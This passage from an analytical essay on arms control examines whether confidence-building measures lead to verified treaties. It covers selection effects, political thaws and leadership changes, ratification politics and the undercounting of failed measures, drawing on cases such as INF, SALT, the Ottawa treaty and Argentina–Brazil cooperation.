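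Sorting weakens the evidence on stepwise access, because the governments that gave up the right to refuse access may have been those with the least to hide. It probably explains much of the record of uninspected bans too, as states with little use for mines were the most likely to join. It may also explain why some CBMs stay voluntary, since a government that does not want a treaty can offer to share information instead. Sorting affects the satellite evidence less, because a state cannot opt out of being photographed from space, although it can still decline to sign a limit.

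States that change their minds after joining a treaty offer a better test of whether inspection helps keep members in. CSIS describes a government that inherits NPT membership, wants the bomb and finds it hard to leave because expelling inspectors would reveal its plans. Leaving the Ottawa treaty was easier for Finland and Poland, which had no inspectors to expel and were open about wanting mines. Inspection may therefore help keep a reluctant member in a treaty by making its exit more alarming to other states. But Russia left the CFE treaty and suspended New START anyway, so this effect is probably weaker for a great power that expects to withstand the reaction.

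### Thaws and changes of leader

The most serious objection to the claim that CBMs lead step by step to treaties is that better relations can produce both. An improvement in relations or a change of government came before the main steps in Europe, in the missile and chemical weapons talks, and in Argentina and Brazil.

An essay in War on the Rocks points out that states have signed agreements when relations were bad as well as when they were good. It gives the INF treaty as an example from bad times, and SALT I and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 as examples from good times. The INF treaty is a debatable choice, because the talks broke down in 1983, when relations were very bad, and succeeded in 1987, when they were improving. The essay itself notes that negotiations often last long enough to span such changes.

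Wan and colleagues think that strong verification requires mutual trust at a time of high vulnerability. Vaynman argues almost the opposite, that political upheaval in one country makes its rivals less sure of what it wants, and that this doubt can make an inspected agreement worth trying. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were arguing in a Miami hotel about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and therefore about how much verification to demand. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses of 1986.

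Suppose a state gains 2 units from an inspected agreement if its rival means to comply, and loses 1 unit if the rival means to cheat. A state that is 90 per cent sure its rival means to cheat expects 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 units and refuses. If a new leader in the rival country reduces that certainty to 50 per cent, the expected value rises to 0.5 units and the agreement becomes worthwhile. Without inspection, the state might gain 4 units with an honest rival but lose 10 with a cheat. At 50 per cent, it would still lose 3 units on average, so it would insist on inspectors.

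In Vaynman's theory, friendly states respond to new doubts by writing down informal arrangements and adding light reporting, while enemies can adopt intrusive inspection without years of CBMs. The INF treaty fits this well, because the two sides had no programme of reciprocal visits to missile factories before they negotiated permanent inspection at the gates. Argentina and Brazil fit less well, because their civilian governments took office in 1983 and 1985 but joint inspections began only under Menem and Collor.

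Changes of leader affect ratification too. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz note that the evidence is mixed for the idea that hawkish leaders can pursue conciliatory policies more easily because voters trust them on security. The US Senate never approved Carter's SALT II treaty but did approve Reagan's INF treaty. It later rejected Clinton's test ban and approved Obama's New START. SALT II went unapproved even though it was designed for satellites to check, so visible weapons and adequate monitoring do not ensure that a signed agreement becomes binding.

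Improving relations can also explain the bans without inspections, since many European governments joined them when they did not expect a war with Russia. They do less to explain which CBMs stay voluntary. The biological weapons protocol collapsed in 2001, when relations between Washington and Moscow were much better than when many Cold War treaties were negotiated.

The best evidence for CBMs therefore comes from years when relations between the blocs were poor. By 1983 the Soviet Union had accepted a zone reaching to the Urals, and in 1984 seismologists from both blocs ran a worldwide trial. A general thaw cannot explain either event, and negotiators later used the results of both.

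### Missing failures

The best-known cases, including several in the table, tend to be those that ended in a treaty, so they probably make CBMs seem to lead to treaties more often than they did. Treaties leave texts, signatures and archives, while a pledge that lapses may leave little more than a press release. If 20 of 100 sets of CBMs led to a treaty, and historians studied all 20 successes but only 20 of the 80 failures, half of the recorded cases would be successes, although the true rate was one in five.

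Kreps's data reduce this problem by including 19 agreements, out of 48, that states proposed but never brought into force. They still leave out ideas that were never formally proposed. The Uppsala analysis begins with agreements, so it cannot show how often a dispute over verification prevented one.

The official record of negotiations can also mislead. SIPRI warned in 1985 that anyone who read only that record would conclude that verification was by far the greatest obstacle to arms control. Governments that did not want limits may have used it as an excuse for delay. SIPRI's example was the Reagan administration's claim that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe treat the failure to ban these weapons as evidence of a real inspection problem. If Washington mainly wanted to keep its options open, the case is weaker support for the link between visible weapons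 and agreement.

Most counts also omit restraint without a treaty. Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with it. Scharre and Lamberth also cite American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, without a formal agreement. Such cases fit the view that states can give up, without inspection, weapons they do not badly need, but they also make it harder to credit a ban with the restraint that follows it. Voluntary measures that prevented a crisis are even harder to count, because there may be no incident to record.
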